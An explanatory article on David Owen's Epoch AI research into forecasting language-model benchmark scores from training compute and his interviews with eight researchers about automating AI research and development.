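# David Owen's research at Epoch AI on predicting benchmark scores and automating AI research

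## Who is David Owen, and what does his work try to find out?

David Owen is a researcher at Epoch AI who studies how well people can forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do. His background is in machine learning, which means building programs that learn from data, and in computer vision, which applies machine learning to images and video. Before Epoch, he worked in an industrial research lab that developed AI models for surgical video, according to the author's note in Owen (2024), *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI, such as the computing power used for each model and the model's test results, and publishes forecasts based on those data. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*.

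Owen's publications on forecasting include:

- **June 2023 and January 2024:** a study of whether computing power predicts language models' test scores. The summary, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), came first and the full paper seven months later.
- **2023:** Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* (2023), a review of the economics literature that Owen wrote with Tamay Besiroglu.
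- **August 2024:** interviews with eight AI researchers about automating their own work, with a full account in Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, funded them.
- **September 2025:** Owen (2025), *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a forecast that the AI developer Google DeepMind commissioned.
- **October 2026:** Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, on a test of whether AI can make a research discovery by itself.

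Owen studies whether forecasters can use the resources that go into a model to predict what it will be able to do, and when AI could do the work of the people who build AI.

### Forecasting abilities from resources

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer has to decide how much to spend on training before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. If the resources used in training predicted a model's abilities well, companies and governments would have some warning of what models could do after the next few years of spending.

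The resource Owen mostly works with is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Based on 2025 trends, Epoch AI expected the largest training runs of 2030 to use about 10^29 FLOP, which would have taken the largest AI cluster of 2020 more than 3,000 years. Because the numbers are so large, researchers count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10^24. The models in Owen's benchmark study spanned five orders of magnitude, so the largest took about 100,000 times as much compute to train as the smallest.

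More compute makes a model better at predicting text, the task it is trained on. Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. If a text reads "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 50% has a loss on that word of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. A model that gave it 90% has a loss of about 0.11. Developers track the average loss over many words.

Loss falls in a regular way as models grow, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Suppose a formula fitted to small models gives a loss of 2.6 for a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and 2.1 for a model ten times as large trained on ten times as much text. The developer then has an estimate of the larger model's loss before paying to train it.

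But few people outside the field care about a model's loss. They want to know whether it can fix a program or solve an equation, and researchers test this with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. AIME, for example, is an American high-school mathematics exam with 15 questions whose answers are all whole numbers. A model that gets 12 of them right scores 80%.

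Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but its benchmark scores can stay flat for a long time and then jump even as the loss falls smoothly. Owen tried to predict those scores by linking compute to loss and loss to scores. He found the link fairly dependable for scores averaged over many tasks and much less so for single tasks.

### When AI could do the work of AI researchers

AI R&D is the research and engineering work that produces new AI systems. If AI took over part of this work, it would speed up its own improvement, because better systems would arrive sooner and could take over still more of the work. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing, whom Owen quotes as predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would be "able to converse with each other to sharpen their wits".

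It has since become a practical matter. Leading AI companies have started to use their own systems to speed up research, so that each generation helps to build the next, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on an expert workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI capabilities at the developer Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's contribution to the research, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

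Owen is cautious about how strong the loop could get. Speeding up single tasks may not speed up a whole project by the same amount. Experiments also need computing power, which may run short, and doing more of a task that matters today may bring diminishing returns.

Much of the discussion is about AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code runner. For their test, Owen and Bye gave agents running on two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each and told them to develop a new training technique. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and try again. The better of the two reached 15% of the improvement that human researchers had achieved with a technique the models had never seen.

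Forecasters also need to separate full from partial automation. Full automation means that AI does a whole task; partial automation means that it makes the person doing the task faster. Owen and Besiroglu collected cases of both. After Google introduced AI translation in 2016 and 2017, the value of online translators' work in the affected language pairs fell by about 30% relative to other pairs. Customers were presumably letting the software do the easier jobs from start to finish, although nobody knows how much correcting they did afterwards. Programmers who used the coding assistant Copilot, by contrast, still built the web server that an experiment required of them, but did so 55% faster than a control group. (The size of such gains varies a good deal. Google found that a similar internal tool shortened its programmers' work cycle by 6%.)

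The difference could be large for AI R&D. A coding assistant makes a company's existing researchers more productive, whereas an agent that does whole tasks effectively adds researchers. The company can run as many copies of the agent as it has chips for.

### What economists could and could not predict

Economists were trying to predict automation well before language models existed, and in 2023 Owen and Besiroglu reviewed their methods for lessons. Economists usually study tasks instead of whole jobs, because technology can change a job's tasks without eliminating the job. Secretaries still exist, for example, but their tasks are very different. Besides full and partial automation, the review covers deskilling, where technology reduces the skill a task requires. For example, when a company gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant, their productivity rose by 14%, with nearly all of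 the gain among the weaker and less experienced workers.

Owen and Besiroglu sorted the methods into three families. In the largest, researchers rate the features of tasks. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers whether machines could fully take over 70 occupations. They then used nine skill measures, such as creativity and social intelligence, to extend the answers to all other jobs, and concluded that about half of US employment was at high risk. That famous figure depended heavily on treating each job as a unit. When other economists rated the individual tasks within jobs, the share at high risk fell to 9% across the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) collected more than 4,500 ratings of specific tasks from over 150 experts, then used a statistical model to infer how automatable some 2,000 work activities were. In 2023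 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a system like ChatGPT could at least double the speed of a task, and used both people and the language model GPT-4 as raters.

Michael Webb used patents instead of expert opinion. He extracted verb-noun pairs from the texts of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in job descriptions. He counted a job as exposed if inventors had patented many ways of doing what it involves. This method belongs to the second family, matching tasks to patents. Its advantage is that a patent shows someone thought the application was worth paying for. Its drawback is that patents reflect past inventions, and Webb's predate the recent wave of language models.

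The remaining method is to ask experts for dates. In a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers, the median answer was that machines would be able to do everything a truck driver or a shop assistant does within ten years, and every occupation in about 80 years. Several respondents suggested that AI researcher might be the last.

The predictions hardly agree with one another. Owen and Besiroglu compared the ratings that different studies had given to the same occupations. For the two most similar AI-focused measures, ratings on one explained only 8% of the variation in ratings on the other. The remaining AI-focused measures had no correlation. The studies also disagree about similar jobs. Statisticians are among the least automatable occupations in a 2017 study by the consultancy McKinsey, while mathematicians are among the most exposed in a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues. Almost the only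 thing the AI-focused measures had in common was that they put managers and professionals at greater risk than older measures did.

This doesn't necessarily mean that most of the measures are wrong. They may pick up different aspects of exposure to AI, and in 2023 there was too little AI automation to check them against. Owen estimates that task ratings and patent matching explained perhaps 1–10% of the changes in hiring and wages from earlier waves of technology. In 2026, Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work* still called the effect of AI on the labour market "largely unpredictable".

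Most of the methods also give no dates, because they only rank tasks from more to less automatable, given what AI can do at the time or is expected to do soon. To turn a ranking into dates, a forecaster would need to know how fast AI will improve and what level of ability each task demands. Even then, the dates would only be for when automation becomes technically possible. When it actually happens depends on costs, regulation and the trouble of reorganising work around a new tool, and many of the ratings leave these out. Owen and Besiroglu wanted a method that could predict when AI would raise productivity on a given task by a given percentage, but found that none existed.

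The dates that surveys produce are not stable. AI Impacts, the group behind the 2022 survey, also asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 round and by 2047 in the 2023 round. Individual answers on when AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks ranged from years to centuries. Surveys of this kind record dates without the reasoning behind them, so a reader cannot tell whether two researchers whose answers are fifty years apart disagree about AI, about the job or about what the question means.

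Looking harder at the standard data would not have helped much. Most of the rating studies draw on O\*NET, an American database that describes the tasks and skills in about 1,000 jobs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) notes that the entry nearest to an AI researcher has 15 tasks. The first is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could mean almost anything. The detail matters because AI can help with one part of a job and do harm in another. In one experiment from the 2023 review, management consultants with access to GPT-4 worked 25% faster when developing product ideas, but their rate of correct answers on a set of business problems fell by 19%.

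Owen had more specific questions about AI R&D than these methods could answer, such as when AI could take over half the hours that researchers put into a leading language model. He therefore interviewed eight researchers for an hour each, using open questions. He asked them to describe their daily work, say which parts they expected AI to take over and why, and judge what it would mean for them if an agent could pass particular tests. They differed widely on the pace of automation, much as the surveys would suggest, but all of them expected coding and debugging to be automated first.

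## How well does training compute predict benchmark scores?

For the benchmark study, Owen gathered scores for language models of 11 architectures, or designs, in 36 sizes. The scores came from two collections of tests, BIG-Bench and MMLU. BIG-Bench contains a wide variety of tasks, such as multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. BIG-Bench Hard is a selection of its more difficult tasks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school biology to professional law. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU are aggregate benchmarks, meaning that their scores are averages over many tasks. Owen also studied BIG-Bench's tasks individually.

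### From model size to predicted score

Training compute alone is a poor basis for comparing models from different developers, because a developer can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes two models that DeepMind trained with the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher.

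Owen's method allows for this difference. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, using a scaling law.
2. Convert the loss into scaled compute, the compute that would reach that loss if model size and data were balanced optimally.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the benchmark score for any amount of scaled compute.
4. Back-test the curve. In a back-test, a forecaster hides later results, predicts them from earlier ones and measures the error. Owen hid the models with the most scaled compute and predicted their scores from the rest.

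The simplest form of the curve is score = 1/(1 + e^−(ax + b)), where x is the logarithm of scaled compute. Fitting determines a, which sets how steep the curve is, and b, which sets where it rises. Owen used simple curves because most tasks had only tens of data points.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, shows how the first two steps work. (The arithmetic is not Owen's.) Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the losses of over 400 models:

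L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss a perfect model would still have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives a size penalty of 0.06, a data penalty of 0.25 and a loss of 2.00. The data penalty is about four times the size penalty because OpenAI trained a very large model on too little text for its size.

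To reach the same loss with the least compute, the total penalty of 0.31 must be divided in the ratio 0.28 to 0.34, or about 0.14 for size and 0.17 for data. At that point, a 1% increase in size lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data. Solving for N and D gives a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.18 trillion tokens, which would take about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. This is GPT-3's scaled compute, a third of the compute OpenAI used. The same calculation gives 1.3 × 10^23 for Gopher and 4.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, although their raw compute is about the same.

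The accuracy of the conversion depends on the formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Owen's Epoch AI colleagues Besiroglu, Erdil and others reconstructed 240 of the original data points and found that the published constants fit them poorly. They traced the problem to rounding and to fitting software that had stopped too early. With their corrected constants, GPT-3's scaled compute is about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP and Chinchilla's rises only to 5.9 × 10^23, so the gap between the two models shrinks from a factor of 4.6 to 3.1.

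The formula also becomes less reliable for models much larger than those used to fit it. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), its errors grew as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted models widened.

### How accurate the predictions were

According to Epoch AI's summary, Owen's predictions of aggregate scores, such as BIG-Bench Hard's, were off by an average of 6 percentage points when he extrapolated to ten times more training compute. The error grew when he extrapolated further. If the compute of large training runs doubles every nine months, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, which is a useful amount of warning.

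Single tasks were harder to predict. Owen could predict over half of them with an error below 10%, and his predictions were clearly better than chance or a simple average for each task. But for a few tasks the error was far larger.

Average scores across tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Averaging also hides sudden jumps. If 20 tasks each jumped from 0% to 100% at a different level of compute, their average would rise in steps of 5 points, and a smooth curve would fit it well.

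When every model still scores near chance on a task, the scores provide almost no information for fitting a curve. For example, two curves can both give a score of 0.2% at 10^22 FLOP and less than 0.1% at 10^21, yet at 10^24 the curve with a = 2 gives 12% and the steeper curve, with a = 3, gives 50%. A benchmark of ordinary size has too few questions for the early scores to show which curve is right. This is consistent with Owen's finding that prediction needs some existing progress on the task.

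Many of the worst predictions were for multiple-choice tasks. One likely reason is that these tasks record only which option the model ranks first. The probability that a model assigns to the right answer can rise steadily for a long time without changing the score, then overtake the wrong options on many questions at once. Some later researchers avoid this by measuring the probability directly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct answer, including on mathematics and programming problems where small models score almost nothing. The results fell on a single curve when plotted against loss.

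### What happened to the BIG-Bench forecast?

In June 2023 Owen extrapolated the curve beyond the models of the time. He projected that, if trends continued, BIG-Bench scores would pass 80%, which he treated as human level, at a scaled compute of around 6 × 10^25 FLOP. He gave about a 90% chance of reaching that level by 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Checking exactly how well training compute predicts benchmark scores requires a model's score, size and training data. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that developers no longer publish the training compute for most leading models. Outsiders can therefore only estimate it.

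Open models, whose developers usually publish these details, have not been large enough to test Owen's forecast, though their scores are compatible with it. The best BIG-Bench Hard score in Pimpale and colleagues' list is 75%, and every listed model whose size and amount of training data are known was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 73%. Its scaled compute under the Chinchilla formula is about 7 × 10^24, an eighth of the level at which Owen expected 80%.

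Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on whether the link between compute and BIG-Bench Hard scores has lasted. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, they collected scores for thousands of open models from 2022 to 2026. They also fitted S-curves, but to the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 70% on BIG-Bench Hard. Curves fitted to one period's models also described the next period's well, with about the intended 2% of new models above the line. When they added models released up to March 2026, the old curve still marked the upper limit.

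Owen predicted the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones, and they complemented his test by predicting newer models' scores from older models' within the same range of compute. The 80% forecast can't be checked exactly from public records, but the relationship it relied on between compute and scores has been stable for this benchmark.

### Where the approach breaks down

Other researchers have found much less regularity in individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores either got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret, or suddenly improved.

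This conflicts with Owen's result less than it seems. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation, so they counted a sudden rise in scores as irregular even when an S-curve would describe it. But they also found that the pattern on a task could change with details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly in another that differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

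The content of the training data matters too, but Owen's conversion uses the Chinchilla formula, which accounts for the number of tokens but not what is in them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as their training data are the same. Owen's models came from many sources, so the same scaled compute did not guarantee the same abilities. In an extreme example from a team at Apple, models trained only on a general collection of web text stayed at chance on programming and mathematics, although their scores on general questions improved predictably.

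Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) also questioned the use of loss to predict scores. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the scores of the largest from the rest. A formula that predicted scores directly from compute had an average error of 1.5 percentage points. Predicting loss first and then using it to predict the score raised the error to between 4.4 and 4.7 points, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

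That comparison doesn't show that Owen should have skipped the loss step, because its models all had the same ratio of data to parameters and the same training recipe, and so had no imbalance to correct. Owen had to compare models like Gopher and Chinchilla, which had different ratios. The experiment shows how accurate predictions can be when one team controls the whole training process, at least up to about seven times the compute used for fitting. Even so, the team left out scores less than 5 points above chance because they were too noisy.

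### Are there better predictors than compute?

One alternative is to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared 77 models on eight benchmarks in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). A single factor, which they interpreted as general capability, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within a family of models from one developer, this factor rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but the rate differed greatly between families. A tenfold increase in compute raised the factor about four times as much in Meta's Llama-2 family as in its older OPT family.

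Ruan and colleagues then predicted the scores of stronger models on four BIG-Bench tasks known for sudden jumps. On two-digit multiplication, the typical error was about 35 percentage points with compute and 10 with general capability. The comparison is a little unfair to Owen, because they used raw compute without his correction for balance. In May 2024 they also published predictions for future models, which remained accurate on 20 newer models that September. Their method requires some benchmark scores from a new model family to predict the rest, so it is of limited use for a model that nobody has trained.

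Pimpale and colleagues did use Owen's scaled compute. They back-tested six ways of predicting the scores of leading models on six benchmarks, with data on 38 models. Some went straight to the score. Others first predicted an overall measure of ability, either the general factor or a rating based on which of two models' answers users prefer. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the score | Starting from scaled compute | Starting from release date |
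|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the general factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Through user ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |

The best predictions started from a model's release date, which stands in for everything that improves over time, including compute and training methods. This ranking is tentative because few models count as leading and some test periods lasted only two months. The errors are not directly comparable with Owen's 6-point error because they were calculated with a measure that gives extra weight to large misses.

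Epoch AI has since built an index of general capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability is far below a benchmark's difficulty scores no better than chance, and one far above it scores close to 100%. In between, the score follows an S-curve, and the slope sets its steepness. Because some models have been tested on several benchmarks, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. It therefore keeps working after a benchmark becomes too easy.

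This is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI now fits the index to 59 benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, and reports scores for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts the benchmark scores so that guessing counts as zero, and allows for known errors in the questions.

Predictions from compute go out of date as developers learn to reach the same capability with less training compute. Ho and colleagues combined the index with compute data and estimated that the amount needed falls to about a sixth each year. If that applied to every benchmark, a score that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP in one year would take 10^25 the next. But Zhang and colleagues found hardly any such change on BIG-Bench Hard. Their data cover open models and the index covers leading ones, which may explain part of the difference. Progress in training methods also seems to have helped some abilities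 much more than others.

### What post-training and reasoning models change

Scaled compute covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions, give answers people prefer or solve problems. Reasoning models also write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which uses more compute per question. Two models with the same scaled compute can therefore get very different scores.

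The effect of post-training depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that models without post-training were already close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies heavily on knowledge, but far behind on difficult mathematics problems. For models with 13 billion parameters, the near-best score on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark rose from 3% to 94% between the start and the end of the data, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the gain came from training small models on more text, but the best mathematics scores also kept rising over time at a given level of compute.

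A forecast based on training compute is therefore likely to be too low for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, and more reliable for knowledge tasks. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too cautious for the same reason, since they counted neither post-training nor the compute used to answer questions. The problem also affects any longer-term forecast that extends benchmark trends, including Owen's for 2030.

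Forecasters can add some of the missing compute to their formulas. Krajewski and colleagues did so for programming problems, where a model can make several attempts and a test can pick out a working program. Their formula uses training compute and the number of attempts to predict the share of problems solved, and its average error was 2.8 percentage points on results left out of the fit. Extra attempts helped more when the model had more training compute. The formula does not cover long chains of reasoning, which use compute in a different way.

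## What did AI researchers expect about automating their own work?

In 2024, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers about how much of their job a model could do. Even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores would not show this.

Owen conducted semi-structured interviews, asking everyone the same main questions and following up on their answers. He asked for predictions about the next five years. The tests for agents consisted of two tasks.

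Participants needed publications at a leading machine learning conference or similar experience. Owen found candidates through recent papers, professional contacts and referrals. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Half of the eight participants had experience developing large language models. Six mainly did research themselves and two mainly managed others.

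Owen analyzed the answers using thematic analysis. He looked for ideas that recurred in response to each question, tagged each participant's answers with them, and then checked the rest of the interviews for the same ideas. The study's counts, such as how many people were optimistic, come from these tags rather than a questionnaire, so they depend partly on how Owen interpreted the answers.

### What the work consists of

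The participants described a loop with four stages. Owen divided the stages into tasks and used the interviews to judge how easily AI could take over each one:

| Stage | Task | Ease of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
| Creating hypotheses | Planning specific experiments | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Writing a first working version of the code | Easier |
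| Designing experiments | Making existing code faster or fit for large-scale use | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Easier |
| Running experiments | Allocating computing power and scheduling jobs | Unclear |
| Running experiments | Watching training runs for faults | Easier |
| Analysing results | Working out what the results mean and why they occurred | Harder |

The loop can contain smaller loops. A researcher who tests a new model design may get a strange result, guess at the cause and run another experiment to check. The cause may be a bug or the most interesting thing about the design.

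The amount of work in the third stage depended on the size of the experiments. Participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned this stage, while one participant kept a large spreadsheet of planned jobs and their times. Most participants also spent time on work outside the loop, such as reading papers and talking to colleagues.

Six of the eight researchers stressed that hypotheses and planning are vital, because a badly chosen topic can make the rest of a project worthless. These tasks seemed to take little time, though Owen could not estimate how much because planning overlaps with reading and designing experiments. Coding and debugging took much longer, and all eight called them important. Senior researchers did less of this work, mostly because they were managing the people who did it. An AI system that could only write and fix code would therefore save many hours but leave the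 most important decisions to people.

### What they expected by 2029

Two extremely optimistic participants thought that within five years a researcher would describe an experiment in ordinary language and an agent would write the code and run it. Judging by how they said they spent their time, this could automate half or more of their work. One of them, P7 (Owen identifies participants only by number), imagined a huge model that managed the code, ran the experiments and perhaps managed the next training run.

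Four researchers were somewhat optimistic. They expected AI assistants to keep improving but thought AI would fully automate few of their tasks. P4 still considered this a significant change, because coding takes up so much of a researcher's time.

The remaining two were pessimistic. They expected assistants to help with routine programming but do little for research. P1 thought the core of research was finding a simple truth in messy data, and doubted that a system trained to predict the next token was close to being able to do that.

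Most participants had low confidence in their predictions, but all eight put coding and debugging first. Owen concluded that they disagreed mainly about when AI would be good enough at this work and how good it needed to be, and much less about which tasks mattered. The five-year forecast period is not over, but events have moved closer to what the optimists predicted. By September 2026 some staff at leading AI companies were delegating all of their coding to AI, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

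### The obstacles they saw

The participants named five things AI would have to get better at. Four people raised reliability. P5 gave the example of an agent that is told to test a new model design and reports that the design failed. The researcher then has to check whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake. If checking takes long enough, the agent saves no time. P2 already had this problem with AI-written code, and added that a human programmer can at least explain what their code was meant to do.

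Four people also named open-ended planning as an obstacle. Debugging has a clear goal, but much research starts from an instruction like P6's example, in which the model scores 75% and the agent must work out how to raise that to 80%. For each of these two obstacles, half of the people who raised it expected substantial improvement within five years.

Three people mentioned long-context reasoning, the ability to use a large amount of material at once. In 2024, developers advertised models that could accept millions of tokens, enough for a whole code repository. P2 objected that a model can accept that much text without being able to use it.

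Two people raised deep reasoning, and two raised novelty. None of them expected substantial improvement on either within five years. P1's example of deep reasoning was writing code for graphics chips, which requires a design that suits both the mathematics of the model and the layout of the hardware. Novelty is a problem because models do worst on tasks far from their training data. P6 pointed out that research at the largest scale often involves methods that have never worked on small models, so there are few examples to learn from. Some of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Much of P5's work was dealing with faults in large computing clusters, which research papers rarely describe.

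Even a capable agent could run into practical problems. Three participants thought agents might need too much computing power, especially if they ran their own experiments, and that labs might prefer to use it for their existing experiments and larger models. Two said researchers need to know their own code. P8 argued that writing the code yourself forces you to notice every decision in it, and that you need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong. If P8 is right, handing over the coding would make the later stages of the loop harder.

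### Two test tasks for agents

Owen took both test tasks from evaluations that were then in development. The tasks resembled real research work and were too hard for the AI systems of 2024, but easier than an unsolved research problem.

The first was to implement a well-defined experiment with sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the tokens before it. A text of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million such pairs, so long texts take a lot of computation to process. Sparse attention skips most of these pairs. If it relates each token only to the previous 500, about 5 million pairs remain. The agent had to add sparse attention to an existing model, train the model a little further and measure its performance.

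The second was to fix a bug in code that uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips. CUDA lets a program run several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. If one stream reads a number before another has finished writing it, the program may crash or give a wrong answer, and this may happen only on some runs.

Five of the eight researchers thought that an agent able to do work like the first task would speed up AI R&D significantly. P4, who had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, said such an agent would automate 60% of their time. Six thought the same of the second task, although most would not give a figure. P3 estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time if it includes everything after the code first fails to work. P5 said an agent wouldn't need to solve the hardest bugs to be useful, because simple ones also slow people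 down.

The others thought the tasks were too easy to matter. P8 said that implementing sparse attention was not very complicated and that an agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". P8 also objected that the CUDA bug produces an explicit error, while the bugs that take up the most time let the program run normally but make the results wrong.

The two participants who were pessimistic about the next five years were also pessimistic about what passing these tests would mean. Owen noted that they might expect the same progress in AI as everyone else and disagree only about how useful it would be. If so, an agent passing the tests would not settle the disagreement, and someone would have to check whether researchers were getting more done.

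When asked how they would detect AI speeding up AI R&D, five participants preferred measuring the productivity of researchers who use AI tools to testing agents that work alone. Three worried that agent tests would miss how AI was actually entering their work, through assistants. The two most optimistic participants wanted agent tests. Owen thought evaluators could use both, with productivity measurements to track assistants and agent tests to detect a sudden, large change.

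The participants also suggested improving the agent tests by using many different codebases, taking bugs from real projects, and recording an agent's average performance as well as its best. P7 suggested inventing bugs similar to real ones, because a bug with a published solution may already be in a model's training data. P5 proposed splitting the sparse attention task into about 15 graded steps to show partial progress. Others wanted tests of more time-consuming work, such as monitoring training runs, and of harder work, such as improving a model with no obvious flaws.

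### From saved hours to faster research

At P4's figure of 60%, automation could multiply P4's output by at most 2.5. (This calculation is not Owen's.) Suppose a project takes 100 hours and an agent takes over 60 of them. If the other 40 stay the same, P4 can finish a project every 40 hours instead of every 100. In general, removing a share f of the hours multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − f).

The gain is smaller if the agent needs supervision. If P4 spent 15 hours checking its work, each project would take 55 hours and output would rise to 1.8 times its original level.

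P1 thought that an AI assistant could improve a researcher's productivity by 20–50% at most, and called even that optimistic. By the same formula, this means saving between a sixth and a third of the researcher's hours. P1's limit applies to partial automation, whereas P4's estimate applies to full automation. P1 thought the important question was when AI would stop complementing researchers' labour and start replacing it, and accepted that this could speed up research suddenly.

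Saving hours may still not speed up progress. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the same formula to chip design, notes that speeding up one step may save no time at all if its output was already waiting for a review or a tool. AI researchers often wait for computing power, so an agent that writes experiments faster can just make the queue longer.

People also change what they work on when a task becomes quicker to do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers and software engineers. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked. One reason may be that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

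The effect could also be larger than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the researcher does the same work as before, but a lab could run many agents at once and try ideas that nobody would have had time for. One of Owen's participants warned that the overall impact could be much greater or much smaller than estimates based on the number of hours.

Researchers have not settled how to convert gains in staff productivity into gains in the overall rate of progress. In 2026 Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity gains would need to be about ten times larger to double its overall rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued in response that speeding up the staff's work about 40 times would much more than double the rate of progress.

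### How much eight interviews can show

Eight people are too few to measure opinion in a field. Even in a random sample, a view held by six of the eight could plausibly be held by anywhere from 35% to 97% of all AI researchers. Owen did not choose his participants at random, and some came through his professional connections.

The time savings are also rough guesses. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, people overestimated the speedup from AI by an average of 40 percentage points. Those people had used the tools, whereas Owen's participants were judging agents that did not exist. Owen acknowledged that the estimates were speculative and suggested measuring how researchers spend their time, for example by recording their screens.

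Participants who disagreed about almost everything else agreed on the order in which tasks would be automated, so that order is more trustworthy than the percentages. Two other sets of interviews help to check the order.

### Did other researchers expect the same?

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, held in March 2024, before Owen published his study. The interviewers started from the point where Owen's study ended, asking the researchers to imagine that AI had already automated their whole company. In this scenario, 30 copies of each employee would each think 30 times as fast as a person, together doing 900 times as much mental work.

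Most of the five expected that computing power for experiments would become the main limit. Their estimates of the overall speedup ranged from about twofold to 20-fold. The most cautious thought that ten years of progress would take four or five years, and the boldest thought that 60 years of progress would take three. Under the formula above, a twofold speedup means that half the time is spent on work that extra thinking cannot shorten, and a 20-fold speedup means that only 5% is.

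The disagreement was partly about how much a lab could learn from small experiments. These need little compute and most of the time they take is spent coding, so automated coding would allow many more of them. But some methods work only in large models, as P6 had also told Owen. One researcher thought that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up experimental work tenfold, while another put the gain at 5%.

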